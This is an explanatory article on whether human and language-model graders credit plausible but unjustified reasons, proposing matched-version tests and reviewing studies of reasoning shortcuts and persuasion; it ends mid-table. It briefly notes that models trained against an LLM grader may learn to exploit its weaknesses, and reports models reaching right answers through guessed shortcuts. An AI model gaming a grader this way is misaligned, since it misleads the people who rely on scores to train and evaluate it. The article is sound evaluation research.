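# Whether graders of AI reasoning reward plausible but unjustified reasons

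## What graders of reasoning score, and what makes a reason good

A grader of AI reasoning, which can be a person or a program, scores the reasons a language model states in support of an answer (its rationale), either along with the answer or instead of it. A language model is a program that produces text in response to text, and current models usually write out some reasoning before giving an answer. Developers and researchers grade this reasoning to measure what a model can do and to train it. The usefulness of the score depends on whether the grader credits any plausible rationale or only a justified one.

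### Who grades, and what the score is for

Some graders are people. Crowd workers, hired online for short tasks, typically see two short arguments and pick the more convincing one. *Persuasion Index* (2026) draws on a collection of 11,650 such pairs that Ivan Habernal and Iryna Gurevych published in 2016. Experts take longer and give more detailed judgments. For *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (2025), Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues read a position on a philosophical or political question and a critique of it, then rated the critique from 0 to 1 on seven scales, including how far it refutes what it attacks and how good it is overall. Rating a short position and critique took 5 to 15 minutes on average.

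An LLM grader is a language model in the same role. It receives the question and the rationale, and sometimes also a reference solution (a correct worked answer for comparison) or a rubric (a written list of criteria with the credit each one earns). It returns a number or a verdict, often after some explanation. In their basic prompt, Cooper and colleagues ask the model to think step by step and then give one overall number. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (Ren, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) uses a more elaborate setup for solutions to hard science problems, a panel of three models that each see the problem and the solution but not the reference answer. Each model returns a yes-or-no verdict on whether the solution took an invalid shortcut, along with the kind of shortcut and the passages that support the verdict. PhD-level experts labelled 300 solutions to check the panel, which went on to grade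 3,528, more than most projects could pay experts to read.

The score is then used for evaluation or training. In evaluation, it ranks models or estimates an ability, and a mistaken score misleads whoever reads the results. In training, it becomes a reward, a number that the training procedure adjusts the model to raise. Mistakes do more harm in training because the procedure favours whatever raised the score, including reasons that look good only to that grader. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge*, a 2026 follow-up to the work of Cooper and colleagues, describes an LLM grader trained on the expert ratings. It names training other models against that grader as the next step, but warns that they may well learn to exploit its weaknesses.

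### Why a right answer is not enough

The easiest way to score a model is to check only its final answer. This isn't enough, because bad reasoning can also lead to right answers.

A 2026 study, *Right Answers, Wrong Reasons*, compared a model's answers with its reasoning on ConceptARC, a set of small coloured-grid puzzles. The solver sees a few grids before and after a change, works out the rule and applies it to a new grid. The model attempted 160 puzzles three times each. A separate language model then read only the reasoning and scored how well it captured the concept. In 38% of the 480 evaluations, either a right answer came with flawed reasoning or a wrong answer came with sound reasoning. Because the figure combines both cases, it is not the share of right answers that lack good reasons. Some of the mismatches may also be the judging model's mistakes.

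Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) graded rules for the same puzzles by hand in *Do AI Models Perform Human-like Abstract Reasoning Across Modalities?*, after trying LLM graders and finding them not good enough. Each model wrote down its rule, and at least two team members had to agree on whether the rule was wrong, captured the intended idea, or merely happened to fit the examples. About 28% of the right answers from o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, rested on a rule that was wrong or merely happened to fit. The figure for human solvers was 8%, although the team could not classify about a fifth of the human rules. In one puzzle, the task is to pick out an object that lies on a patterned background. o3's rule was to find the one colour absent from the first row and the first column, and crop the grid around it. This works on every example shown but would fail if an object touched the top row.

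Answer checks can also give too little credit. When o3 received the puzzles as images, it stated the intended rule in about 27% of the cases where its grid was wrong.

Ren and colleagues report a similar pattern in mathematics, physics and chemistry. Of the answers that an answer check would credit, their panel flagged between 8.2% (Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview) and 44.1% (GPT-4.1) as the product of a shortcut, such as guessing a formula or trying candidates until one fits. The panel missed 39% of the shortcuts that experts had confirmed and wrongly flagged 17% of the solutions that experts had cleared. Ren and colleagues therefore treat their figures as lower bounds, but at those error rates that holds only when more than about 30% of solutions are shortcuts. Below that level, false alarms outnumber misses and the panel would flag too many. It flagged only 2.2% on easy problems, so its false alarm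 rate evidently varies with the material. The exact percentages are less reliable than the finding that every model tested reached some right answers without a proper derivation.

One example from Ren and colleagues also shows that a good reason need not follow the intended method. The problem gives a 32-digit number and asks for the six consecutive primes whose product it is. A model took the sixth root to estimate the primes' size, tested nearby odd numbers for primality and multiplied runs of primes until one matched. Ren and colleagues count this as a shortcut because it skips the number theory the problem was meant to test. But it seems to justify the answer completely. A whole number has only one prime factorization, so six primes that multiply to the given number must be the right six. A grader of number-theoretic skill may fairly mark the solution down, but a grader of justification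 should give it full credit.

### Three tests of a reason

Justification therefore needs a definition that does not depend on the expected method. Informal logic, the study of reasoning in ordinary language, has had one since the 1970s, when Ralph Johnson and Anthony Blair proposed in their textbook *Logical Self-Defense* that premises should be acceptable, relevant and sufficient. Many later systems adopted these criteria. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informal Logic*, a premise is acceptable if it is true or, where truth is not easily ascribed, at least reasonable. It is relevant if it gives the conclusion any support at all, and the premises together are sufficient if that support is strong enough for a reader to accept the conclusion. Hitchcock (2014), in *Groundwork in the Theory of Argumentation*, lists the corresponding fallacies: problematic premise, irrelevant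 reason and hasty conclusion. The criteria have drawn criticism, and Blair himself keeps them only "in much-modified roles" in *Relevance, Acceptability, and Sufficiency Today*, but they still work well for sorting the rationales that a grader sees.

A justified rationale passes all three tests. A plausible but unjustified rationale sounds like a good reason but has a false premise, an irrelevant point or an important gap. An empty reason looks like a reason but adds no support, usually because it restates the conclusion. The following rationales are all offered for the same true claim, that 91 is not prime.

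| Rationale | Assessment |
|---|---|
| 7 × 13 = 91. | Justified |
| 91 is divisible by 3. | Fails acceptability: the premise is false |
| Its digits in reverse make 19, which is prime. | Fails relevance: true, but no support for the claim |
| Only one number from 90 to 99 is prime. | Fails sufficiency: 91 might be that one |
| It has divisors other than 1 and itself. | Empty: this is what "not prime" means |

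An answer check gives all five full marks. Texts like these, which share a question and conclusion but give different reasons, are matched versions. They let a tester see how the reason alone affects a grader's score.

Whether a reason is sufficient depends on the standard the task requires. For example, only one number in the nineties is prime, so 91 is probably not prime. That reasoning is enough for a bet but not for a proof, so a grader needs to know which the task requires. Undeserved credit is the amount by which a rationale's score exceeds what its justification deserves under the stated standard.

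### Plausibility, faithfulness and brevity

A rationale is plausible when readers find it convincing, but readers can find bad reasons convincing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an old division between logic, which treats an argument as an attempt to justify a conclusion, and rhetoric, which treats it as an attempt to persuade an audience. It also reports Mark Battersby and Sharon Bailin's view that fallacies are patterns of argument that persuade more than they should given what they prove. Crowd workers who pick the more convincing of two arguments are measuring persuasion, but the label "argument quality" obscures this because it also covers other judgments. *Towards a Perspectivist Turn in Argument Quality Assessment* (2025), a survey of datasets under that label, classifies Habernal and Gurevych's convincingness pairs under effectiveness, while a companion dataset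 by the same two researchers has labels for relevance and sufficiency. Anyone who builds a grader from such data should check what the raters were asked to judge.

LLM graders have a similar weakness. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026) reports that the mere presence and fluency of reasoning easily sway weak LLM graders, which then overrate wrong answers. Strong graders use the reasoning more selectively, but well-written misleading chains can still fool them.

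A rationale is faithful when it reflects what produced the answer, which is a separate question from whether it justifies the answer. A model might retrieve an answer from its training data and then write a flawless proof of it, and the proof would justify the answer without being faithful. A rationale can also seem faithful but justify nothing. Ren and colleagues quote a model that wrote "I will bet on a small solution I missed" before it proposed a candidate, which looks like a candid account of a guess. Beger and colleagues could not be certain that the rules their models wrote down were the rules that produced the grids, although the two tended to agree in the text version of the puzzles. A grader can often assess justification from the written rationale alone, but assessing faithfulness generally requires evidence about the model as well.

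A rationale can be short and still be good. "7 × 13 = 91" shows that 91 is not prime, though it leaves out the step from having such factors to not being prime, which any competent reader can supply. Ordinary arguments often leave premises unstated, and informal logicians recommend filling them in so that the argument is as credible as possible, then assessing the supplied premises like any others. In one of the encyclopedia's examples, the murderer was very strong, so George cannot be the murderer. The unstated premise is that George is not very strong. The argument can omit this if everyone knows he is frail, but if his strength is in dispute, it has skipped the point that needs arguing. A gap matters when the missing step is false, doubtful or about as hard to establish as the conclusion.

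Graders can also be too charitable. Cooper and colleagues found it hard to rate vague critiques that hinted at a good objection without quite making it. These critiques often came from language models. Some contained a correct point, seemingly by accident, followed by text that showed a misunderstanding of it.

### A worked example: the "ought" in the wrong premise

The dataset of Cooper and colleagues contains a pair of critiques in which nearly everything is equal except the reason. The position under attack concerns the is/ought gap, the thesis usually traced to David Hume that no claim about what someone ought to do follows from purely descriptive claims. It offers this supposed counterexample:

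1. Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.
2. Everything that Aunt Dahlia believes is true.
3. So Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.

The conclusion does follow from the premises. According to this position, both premises are also descriptive, since one is about a person's beliefs and the other is about whether those beliefs are true, so the argument derives an "ought" from two "is" statements.

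Both critiques accept that the inference is valid and correctly conclude that it does not bridge the gap. One critique's reason is that Premise 1 already contains an "ought", and three experts rated that critique 0.00, 0.00 and 0.05 overall. The other locates the "ought" in Premise 2, and the same experts rated it 0.95, 1.00 and 1.00.

The critique of Premise 1 fails because the premise uses the word "ought" only to report what Dahlia believes. Someone who thinks there are no moral obligations can accept Premise 1 and add that Dahlia is mistaken. "Contains an ought" can be read in two ways, and the critique doesn't pass all three tests on either reading. If the phrase means that the word occurs in the sentence, the critique is true but irrelevant to whether the premise is descriptive. If it means that the premise commits anyone to an obligation, the critique would settle that question if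 it were true, but it is false.

Premise 2, by contrast, has to imply a moral principle to get from Dahlia's belief to Bertie's duty. The principle is an odd one: whenever Dahlia believes someone ought to do something, that person ought to do it. Someone who denies all obligations can accept that Dahlia holds the belief, but must then reject Premise 2. A critic who objects to Premise 2 has therefore found the step that introduces the "ought".

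The two look similar on the surface. The experts gave the Premise 1 critique full marks for clarity and for attacking something central to the position, and found no padding in it. Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released in 2025, rated it 0.9 overall, with 0.9 for strength and 1.0 for correctness. Its written explanation even included the fact that defeats the critique, which is that Premise 1 describes what someone believes. But this was followed by the claim that the premise "smuggles in normative content through the belief's content" and a reference to a well-known fallacy. Cooper and colleagues attributed the error to the model not actually thinking about the case, and found that a prompt with worked examples prevents some failures of this sort.

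The three experts average about 0.02, so the undeserved credit on this item is close to 0.9. Score inflation is the grader's mean score minus the mean expert score over a whole set of items. This item can't show how large score inflation is, because it is a single item and because Cooper and colleagues chose it as one of Opus 4's largest mistakes. Newer models also appear to do better. Cooper and colleagues measured how often a grader puts two critiques of the same position in the wrong order, weighted by how far apart the expert ratings are, and Opus 4 scored 0.099. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* reports 0.050 for the later Opus 4.8, but on a different selection of critiques, so the comparison is approximate.

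### Whether a good reason is a matter of taste

Someone might object that on questions like these, "good reason" means little more than "reason I like". They might argue that if philosophers can't agree on whether moral claims follow from facts, their scores for arguments on that question can hardly be a standard for anyone else.

The example is already evidence against this. Moral realists and sceptics agree that a report of a belief can be true while the belief is false, and that is enough to show that the Premise 1 critique fails. Cooper and colleagues give another example, in which Alice proposes utilitarianism, the theory that the right act is the one that produces the most good overall, and Bob objects that the theory runs into trouble when the amounts of good are infinite. If Alice has limited her claim to finite cases, Bob's objection is nearly irrelevant, and both utilitarians and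 their opponents can see that. People who disagree about a conclusion can still agree that a premise is false, that a point is irrelevant or that a step is missing. *Bad Arguments and Objectively Bad Arguments* (Hoffmann and Catrambone, 2023) looks for criteria of this sort, which apply objectively to any argument whose reason is supposed to justify its conclusion.

Some evidence suggests that experts can agree on how strong an argument is even when they disagree about its conclusion. Four raters scored the same 52 critiques without seeing one another's scores, and two others scored part of the set. They then spent seven to eight hours in meetings discussing their differences, with instructions to change a rating only for reasons to do with the argument itself. The vast majority of large disagreements shrank to 0.3 or less between any two raters, on a scale from 0 to 1. In one case, the raters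 largely agreed on the strength of a critique while holding opposite views on whether its conclusion was correct. This evidence is modest because the raters were a small circle of collaborators, long discussion draws people together whatever the instructions, and 0.3 is a wide margin on that scale. Still, a score of 0.9 is far outside that margin when three experts give scores near 0.

Three large disagreements remained after the discussion, and one of them seems to be a matter of taste. The position was that only interference by other people can reduce someone's freedom. The critique was that this counterintuitively makes a person unfree to walk if their government removed their legs at birth, but not if they were born without legs. The overall ratings ranged from 0.35 to 0.78, depending on how compelling each rater found the comparison. When a rationale rests on an intuition like this,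 a grader that disagrees with a single expert's score is not necessarily wrong.

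## How to test a grader with matched good and bad reasons

A single mistake like Opus 4's on the Premise 1 critique doesn't show whether a grader habitually credits plausible but unjustified reasons. A tester needs many questions, each with its own matched versions, to find out. The test takes expert time but no access to the grader's inner workings, so it can be used on both human graders and language models.

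### The procedure

The tester picks questions like those the grader will face in use and sets one correct conclusion for each. The tester then prepares four answers to each question, all with the same conclusion. One gives no reason (N), and the others give an empty reason (E), a plausible but unjustified reason (P) or a justified reason (J).

Suppose a town put speed cameras at the ten junctions that had the most accidents last year, and accidents there fell by 30% this year. The question is whether the fall shows that the cameras worked. In all four versions, the conclusion is that it does not.

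| Version | Reason given for "No, it does not" |
|---|---|
| N | None |
| E | The drop of 30% does not establish that the cameras had any effect on the number of accidents at these junctions. |
| P | A camera photographs a car that is already speeding, so it comes too late to prevent an accident at the junction. |
| J | The town picked these junctions for their high counts, and counts picked for being high usually fall the next year anyway. |

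The justified reason holds because a junction tops one year's list partly through bad luck, which seldom repeats. The plausible reason fails because some drivers know about the camera and slow down before they reach it. The empty reason only repeats the conclusion. This kind of control goes back to a 1970s experiment at a photocopier, which the next section describes.

Experts who don't know the intended labels then read the versions and decide which reasons are acceptable, relevant and sufficient. They should work separately, because people's grades drift towards an earlier grade they have seen, as Nagl (2026) reports in *SoK*, a survey of how people and models grade legal answers. They should also recheck their ratings. In Cooper and colleagues' rating exercise, the main rater's first ratings differed from the group's final average by 0.123 on a weighted measure of error across the rating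 scales. After she rechecked most of them, and before any discussion, the difference was 0.077.

The tester drops questions on which the experts still disagree. Mistaken labels limit the score that even a perfect grader can expect. If one P reason in ten is in fact sound, a perfect grader can only guess on those pairs, so it will agree with the labels on about 95% of all pairs. Clear cases are the safest items. Cooper and colleagues found that ratings of strength between about 0.2 and 0.8 were hard to pin down, whereas raters could usually name the cause of a disagreement near either end of the scale. A grader that handles the clear cases may still fail on subtler ones.

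Next, the tester makes the reasons match in length and style. The three reasons in the table have 21 words each. Where lengths differ, cutting the longer text is better than padding the shorter one, because padding is itself a fault that a grader may mark down.

The versions then go to the grader in random order. An LLM grader should get each version in a fresh conversation, because seeing all four together would let it compare them instead of scoring each one on its own. A human rater should see only one randomly chosen version of each question. The instructions must state that the score is for the reason and explain how strong a reason has to be. Otherwise, it would not be a mistake for a grader to give full marks to a correct answer with no reason.

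LLM graders can give the same text different scores on different runs, so each version needs several runs. Nagl recommends reporting how much of the variation in scores comes from the runs and how much from real differences between the answers. More runs don't replace more questions, because scoring a hundred questions five times each still tests the grader on only a hundred questions. A grader can also give the same wrong score on every run.

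It also helps to write down beforehand how each change to a text may affect the score. Nagl proposes such a list for legal exams: removing a decisive reason must lower the score, padding must not raise it, and a defensible solution by another route must keep its credit. A tester can check the last requirement with a second justified version that takes a different route, since a grader that only checks for the expected method will do well whenever J follows it.

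### What the differences measure

Suppose a hypothetical grader gives mean scores of 0.20 to responses with no reason, 0.35 to those with an empty reason, 0.70 to those with a plausible but unjustified reason, and 0.80 to those with a justified reason.

| Measure | What it estimates | Invented grader |
|---|---|---|
| E − N | Credit for the form of a reason | 0.15 |
| P − N | Credit for any plausible reason | 0.50 |
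| J − P | Credit for justification | 0.10 |
| (P − N) / (J − N) | Share of the available gain that an unjustified reason collects | 0.83 |

A justified reason adds 0.60 to the score of the bare conclusion, and an unjustified one adds 0.50, or 83% as much. An empty reason adds 0.15, so the remaining 0.35 is the credit this grader gives for plausibility. E is also a fairer baseline than N when length may affect the score, because a text with no reason has to be shorter.

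The grader should match the experts' scores for the same versions. An unjustified reason may deserve a little credit, and if the experts gave the P versions 0.25 on average, the grader's undeserved credit on them would be 0.45. For the two critiques of the is/ought argument, the experts' J − P was 0.97. Claude Opus 4 gave the bad critique 0.9 out of 1, so its J − P on that pair could be at most 0.1.

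The ratio should be calculated from mean scores over all questions, because J − N can be close to zero on a single question, which makes the ratio unstable. The ratio also doesn't show how large the differences are. A grader with mean scores of 0.70, 0.74 and 0.75 for N, P and J has a ratio of 80%, but its main problem is that its scores hardly change with the reasons given.

A mean J − P of 0.10 can arise in different ways. One grader might score the justified version 0.10 higher on every question, always ranking the pair correctly but by too small a margin. Another might score the two versions a full point apart on one question in ten and equally on the rest. The tester should therefore also report how often J scores above P. Ties need a rule, especially with graders that only pass or fail. Cooper and colleagues count a tie as half an error, which gives the first grader 100% and the second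 55%.

These measures are differences between scores from the same grader, so the grader's general leniency cancels out. That helps with diagnosis, but anyone who compares the scores with a pass mark must also check whether the scores are too high or too low overall. Nagl makes the same point about correlation. A grader can correlate perfectly with human graders even if every grade it gives is three points too high, which doesn't affect a ranking but can change which answers pass.

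Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025) ran a similar experiment in *Arguments that Alter Minds*. They took 100 multiple-choice commonsense questions from two sets and kept the right answer and one wrong answer to each. GPT-4o wrote an argument for and an argument against every answer. People and 17 language models then rated how plausible each answer was, from 1 to 5, with no argument, one argument or both. An argument for a wrong answer raised people's mean rating by 0.47 on one set and 0.45 on the other. The models' ratings rose about twice as much, by 0.82 to 1.03 depending on the set and the group of models.

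This resembles P − N, but some of the rise may be deserved. No expert sorted the arguments into justified and unjustified ones, and a fair point that a rater had overlooked ought to raise the rating. The raters also scored the answer, whereas a grader of reasoning scores the argument. Arguments for right answers lowered people's ratings by 0.26 and 0.44, which is hard to interpret because the human ratings without an argument came from an earlier study. Palta and colleagues suggest that arguing for something obvious makes people doubt it. But if the new raters kept closer to the middle of the scale, that would also lower the ratings of right answers and raise those of wrong ones. This can't be the whole explanation, because arguments against wrong answers lowered the ratings of those answers. A tester can avoid this problem by collecting scores for all versions at the same time from the same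 pool of raters.

### How many questions it takes

Suppose a grader ranks J above P in 60 of 100 pairs. The standard error of that share is the square root of 0.6 × 0.4 / 100, or about 0.049, so the 95% interval, 1.96 standard errors on either side, is roughly 50% to 70%. The result barely rules out a grader that chooses at random, and it is also compatible with one that is right 70% of the time. Halving the width of the interval takes four times as many pairs, so with 400 pairs and the same share it would be about 55% to 65%.

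The same calculation applies to mean differences. If J − P averages 0.10 over 100 questions, with a standard deviation of 0.30 across questions, the 95% confidence interval for the mean runs from about 0.04 to 0.16. The grader then does reward justification, though perhaps only slightly.

Results from small sets of expert ratings are even less certain. Cooper and colleagues tested GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, against the final ratings of 52 critiques that several experts had discussed. Its weighted ranking error was 0.068, give or take 0.07, while the experts' own first ratings had errors between 0.007 and 0.024. Because GPT-5's interval reaches down to zero, the test does not clearly show that it is worse than the experts. Cooper and colleagues advise taking these results "with a large pinch of salt".

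### Why overall agreement hides the fault

Most reports on graders give one figure for agreement with experts, such as accuracy or a correlation. A grader can score well on both measures and still credit every plausible but unjustified reason.

Imagine a test set with 40 justified rationales, 40 answers without a reason and 20 plausible but unjustified rationales. The experts pass only the 40 justified ones. The grader passes anything with a plausible reason, so it passes 60 items. It agrees with the experts on 80 of the 100, an accuracy of 80%. For two sets of yes-or-no verdicts, the correlation is

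(share both pass − product of the two pass rates) / √(0.4 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.4) = (0.40 − 0.24) / 0.24 = 0.67.

The grader is wrong on all 20 items that test whether it can tell a good reason from one that is only plausible, though many readers would take its figures of 80% and 0.67 as signs of a decent grader.

A grader that errs at random on one item in five, regardless of the kind of item, is also 80% accurate, but it rejects 16 of the 20 unjustified rationales. Its correlation with the experts is only 0.59, so choosing between the two graders by correlation would favor the one that never catches a plausible but unjustified rationale.

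A ranking measure over the whole set doesn't help much either, because the undiscerning grader still scores 83%. Of the set's 2,400 pairs of one item that deserves to pass and one that doesn't, the grader orders 1,600 correctly because the bad item has no reason. It ties the other 800, and each tie counts as half an error.

All of these figures depend on the mix of items. With 10 unjustified rationales and 50 bare answers, the same grader would reach 90% accuracy without having improved. Reporting results separately for each kind of item, especially J against P, avoids this problem.

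Published checks on graders can leave out bad answers. One legal benchmark in Nagl's survey compared its grader with official scores on three exam scripts, all of which had passed, so the comparison can't show whether the grader would fail a bad script. A Polish study did include failures. An exam committee gave three model-written judgments 8 to 37 points out of 100 and failed all three for fundamental errors. A language model given the committee's criteria and the correct legal analysis scored them 85 to 90. Three texts are too few to estimate an error rate, but whether a grader is safe to use depends on how it scores texts like these, and an average over a large set could easily hide such errors.

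### Where to get realistic bad reasons

The P versions are the hardest to write because they must persuade a careless reader but not a careful one. The two main ways to get them are to damage good rationales on purpose and to collect real mistakes made by models.

To damage a good rationale, the tester changes as little as possible, for instance by making one premise false or cutting a step that the conclusion depends on. The two versions then match almost perfectly, and the tester knows exactly where the fault is. But if the edit changes a figure in the second line and the fifth line still uses the old one, a grader can catch the mismatch without following the argument, and will seem better than it is. A changed digit deep in a long calculation can make a grader seem worse than it is, because it may be harder to notice than the mistakes that models tend to make. Edits are also limited to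 the faults that the tester thinks of.

Mistakes collected from models are closer to those the grader will have to judge in use. The tester needs answers that reach the right conclusion for a bad reason, and o3's answers to the grid puzzles of Beger and colleagues suggest that these aren't rare. But because nobody wrote them as part of a matched pair, they differ in length and style from whatever good rationale the tester sets beside them. One solution is for an expert to repair the model's rationale with as few changes as possible. The repaired text then serves as J and keeps the model's style.

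How a tester selects from the collected mistakes also affects the results. For part of their dataset, Cooper and colleagues had language models write many critiques and had their best LLM graders rate them all. They took critiques on which the graders disagreed, along with some that the graders had rated highly, rightly or wrongly, and made the final selection by hand. This method finds difficult items with little effort, but graders will make more mistakes on such a set than in ordinary use. Comparing graders on this set is also unfair to those used in the selection, because it includes their known mistakes but not those of other graders. To measure how often a grader fails, a tester should draw items at random, and keep the hand-picked hard ones for finding out what it fails on.

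Edited and collected mistakes distort the result in different ways, so it helps to use both and report them separately. A grader that catches the edited mistakes but misses the collected ones has probably learned to spot edits.

### Other differences that can decide the score

The test works only if the versions differ in nothing but the reason. The most damaging mistake is to let the conclusion change too. If the bad rationales end in wrong answers and the good ones in right answers, a grader can separate them perfectly by checking only the answer. The procedure therefore uses the same correct conclusion for every version of a question. Testing whether a grader also credits plausible reasons for wrong conclusions requires a separate set. For a mathematical claim, that set can't include a J version, because a false statement has no valid proof, so the tester can compare only N, E and P.

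Length is easier to overlook. The two critiques of the is/ought argument open with the same sentence, but the bad one has 28 words and the good one about 95, so a grader that preferred longer texts would rank them correctly. Nagl cites evidence that LLM graders do favour long answers and that people's grades for law exams rise with length. A quick check is to rank every pair by word count alone. If that puts J above P much more than half the time, the set needs more work.

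A grader may also be able to guess the label from who wrote the text. In Cooper and colleagues' dataset, the model-written critiques are disproportionately weak, and the long ones that the team wrote in its own style are almost always strong. The raters couldn't see the source, but it was often obvious. The team suspects that a grader could do well on the dataset "in meaningless ways" by picking up on such differences. The same problem arises when testers ask a model for a poor, a middling and a good answer. Nagl describes a legal benchmark made this way, in which everything about the answers improved together. Attorneys who compared those answers in pairs recovered the intended order almost perfectly, but that doesn't show that they, or a model that agreed with them, could tell a sound argument from a well-written one. It is safest to have the same writer or model produce both P and J.

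Many bad rationales are partly right. If a P version makes one good point before it goes wrong, a grader that gives it 0.3 may be correct. This is the main reason to ask experts for scores as well as labels. Counting true sentences won't settle the right score. Cooper and colleagues traced many of their large disagreements about correctness to raters who had misjudged by eye what proportion of the claims was right. In a long rationale, one early mistake can also make every later step wrong, even though each follows from the one before. German exam law, as Nagl describes it, forbids examiners to penalise such an error twice. A standard for mathematical proof might give no credit after the first false step. The tester can use either rule but has to choose one before the experts start scoring.

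### Planted controls in the Defining Issues Test

Psychologists have long mixed bad reasons with good ones, though for another purpose. The Defining Issues Test is a questionnaire on moral judgement that James Rest and his colleagues first published in 1974. It presents short dilemmas, such as whether a father may steal food for his starving family from a rich man who is hoarding it. For each dilemma, respondents rate the importance of twelve considerations and rank the most important ones.

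A few of those considerations mean nothing. The Center for the Study of Ethical Development's *About the DIT* describes them as lofty-sounding statements in complex language, included to detect respondents who are trying to fake a high score. An invented example would be "whether the structure of need is prior to the totality of ownership". These items can catch fakers because the genuine items are fragments too. Rest, Narvaez and colleagues (1999) explain in *DIT2* that each genuine item is short and cryptic, and gives just enough of a line of thought for readers to complete it from ideas they already hold. Someone who lacks those ideas can't tell a genuine item from a meaningless one.

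A tester can use the same device for the empty version of a reason. A restatement in plain words is easy to recognise as empty, so the tester can add a second restatement in grand language. If the grader scores the grand one higher, it is giving credit for the wording.

The questionnaire's researchers also use these controls to discard respondents, but such screening can exclude too many people. *Moral decision-making at night and the impact of night work*, a study that used the questionnaire, mentions a score above 8 on the meaningless items as possible grounds for exclusion. The original reliability checks typically excluded more than 10% of a sample, and Rest and colleagues later wondered whether they had been too strict. When 200 people took both the old and the revised questionnaire, 77% passed the old checks and 96% passed a newer set, and the revised version with the newer checks performed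 at least as well on the team's measures of validity. These figures cover all the checks together, including those for random answers and missing data, so they don't show how many people failed because of the meaningless items. Still, anyone who uses empty reasons to screen human raters should first test the cut-off on readers known to be careful, because some of them will find sense in almost anything.

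## Whether human raters reward unjustified reasons

The photocopier experiment is well known as evidence that people accept almost any reason. Langer, Blank and Chanowitz (1978), in *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action*, describe how 120 adults at a New York university responded when a stranger asked to use the copier before them. The stranger gave some people no reason, some an empty reason ("because I have to make copies") and others a real one ("because I'm in a rush"). The favour counted as large if the stranger had more pages to copy than the person being asked. The table shows the share who agreed, with group sizes in brackets.

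| Request | Small favour | Large favour |
|---|---|---|
| No reason | 60% (15) | 24% (25) |
| Empty reason | 93% (15) | 24% (25) |
| Real reason | 94% (16) | 42% (24) |

For small favours, the empty reason worked as well as the real one. For large favours, the empty reason made no difference, and the advantage of the real reason fell just short of statistical significance. Langer and colleagues had predicted this pattern because they thought people grant small favours out of habit once they hear something in the form of a reason, but pay attention to its content when agreeing would inconvenience them more.

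Across both sizes of favour, 37.5% of people agreed without a reason, 50% with the empty reason and 62.5% with the real one, so the empty reason had half the effect of the real one. People who retell the experiment often leave out the large favours and conclude that any reason is as good as a real one. The groups were also very small. For small favours, 14 of 15 people agreed with the empty reason, compared with 9 of 15 without a reason, and the 95% interval for that difference runs from about 5 to 61 percentage points. The empty reason's advantage was larger for small favours than for large ones, but this could be due to chance, since the interval for the contrast runs from about −3 to 70 points.

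Valerie Folkes tested other reasons at the copier in *Mindlessness or mindfulness* (1984), a partial replication. In her first study, with 82 people, "because I don't want to wait" persuaded fewer than "because I feel really sick". In two more studies, with 42 and 96 people, reasons within the asker's control, such as not wanting to wait, also did worse than the requests from the original experiment. Neither study reproduced the original result. A fourth, in which 69 undergraduates received instructions meant to make them think harder about the requests, also suggested that people attend to a reason's content. Folkes did not repeat the original conditions exactly, and her samples were small too. Still, both reasons in her first study had the same form, so form alone can't explain why one worked better.

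Agreeing to a request is also different from judging a reason. Nobody asked the people at the copier whether "I have to make copies" was a good reason. They could have found it silly and still let the stranger go first, because refusing is awkward and waiting takes only a minute or so. The experiment does suggest that raters might be careless when they have little to lose. Someone who scores hundreds of rationales for a flat fee and never hears about mistakes loses little by passing a bad one, so their situation is more like the small favour than the large one. But finding out whether raters give credit for empty or unjustified reasons requires studies in which people judge the reasons themselves.

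### Plausible stories in place of evidence

For *The Skills of Argument* (1991), the psychologist Deanna Kuhn asked people why children fail at school and how they would prove that they were right. Many answered with a story about how their proposed cause could lead to failure, for instance that a child whose parents take no interest will stop trying. Kuhn called this pseudoevidence, because it explains how a cause might work without showing that it does. Comparing the children of involved parents with those of less involved parents would be genuine evidence. *Explanation and Evidence in Informal Reasoning* (Brem and Rips, 1995) reports that 66% of those with a college education and 29% of the others gave genuine evidence on this topic, which people said they knew well.

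Such a story is usually relevant but not sufficient by the three tests of a good reason. People might offer one because they mistake it for proof, or only because they have nothing better. To find out which, Brem and Rips asked 20 people with at least two years of college about 16 issues. They asked half of the people to give the evidence they would use to convince someone, and the other half to describe the ideal evidence, as if they could obtain any information. Of the answers that fitted either of Kuhn's categories, 35% were genuine evidence in the first group and 58% in the second. Many people evidently know what good evidence would look like but don't have it. Yet those who told a general causal story were about equally satisfied with it in both groups, at 3.81 and 3.79 on a scale from 0 to 7.

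Brem and Rips then had 24 undergraduates rate the strength of evidence that someone else had written, with one piece for each issue. The plausible stories averaged 4.13 and the genuine evidence 3.86. This comes close to measuring J − P, the credit for justification, which is slightly negative here. The difference was only marginally significant, so it's safer to conclude that the students gave both kinds about the same credit.

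The test is not quite fair to the students, because Brem and Rips sorted the evidence by type, not strength. Some of the genuine evidence described a single case and deserved a modest score. But some came from field studies with random assignment and statistically significant results, which a discerning rater should have scored well above any story.

Brem and Rips conclude from all their experiments that people overrate explanations when they know little about the subject or can't think of an alternative. For example, a rationale might argue that the speed cameras from the previous section worked because drivers saw them and slowed down. Unusually high accident counts tend to fall by themselves, so the 30% drop might have happened without any cameras. Readers who don't know this may see no other explanation and take the rationale as proof.

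Kuhn and Felton later studied what people notice about arguments of each kind. Education for Thinking's *Performance levels in citing epistemic strengths and weaknesses of arguments* gives the results for groups ranging from young teenagers to graduate students. Depending on the group, 11% to 76% of people mentioned the strength of evidence, such as that it describes something that really happened. But no more than 26% of any group mentioned that an explanation could be wrong or was only a theory. Some people may have noticed this weakness without mentioning it, but those who didn't notice it would have had no reason to mark a plausible story down.

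### Arguments written to order

A language model can write a plausible argument for almost any claim. Palta and colleagues studied how such arguments affect people by having GPT-4o argue for and against right and wrong answers to commonsense questions. One question asks where someone without a car might listen to talk radio in private, and the right answer is the bedroom. GPT-4o argued against this answer by saying that people in many households share bedrooms. This is a weak objection, since a shared bedroom may still be the most private place available.

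The team collected 3,000 ratings from people in the United States, recruited online and paid $15 an hour. Five people rated each answer with an argument for it, five with an argument against it and five with both. The scale ran from 1 (impossible) through 3 (plausible) to 5 (very likely). The table gives the mean human ratings. The means for answers without an argument come from the team's earlier study.

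| Answer | No argument | For | Against | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, social questions | 4.11 | 3.84 | 2.72 | 3.36 |
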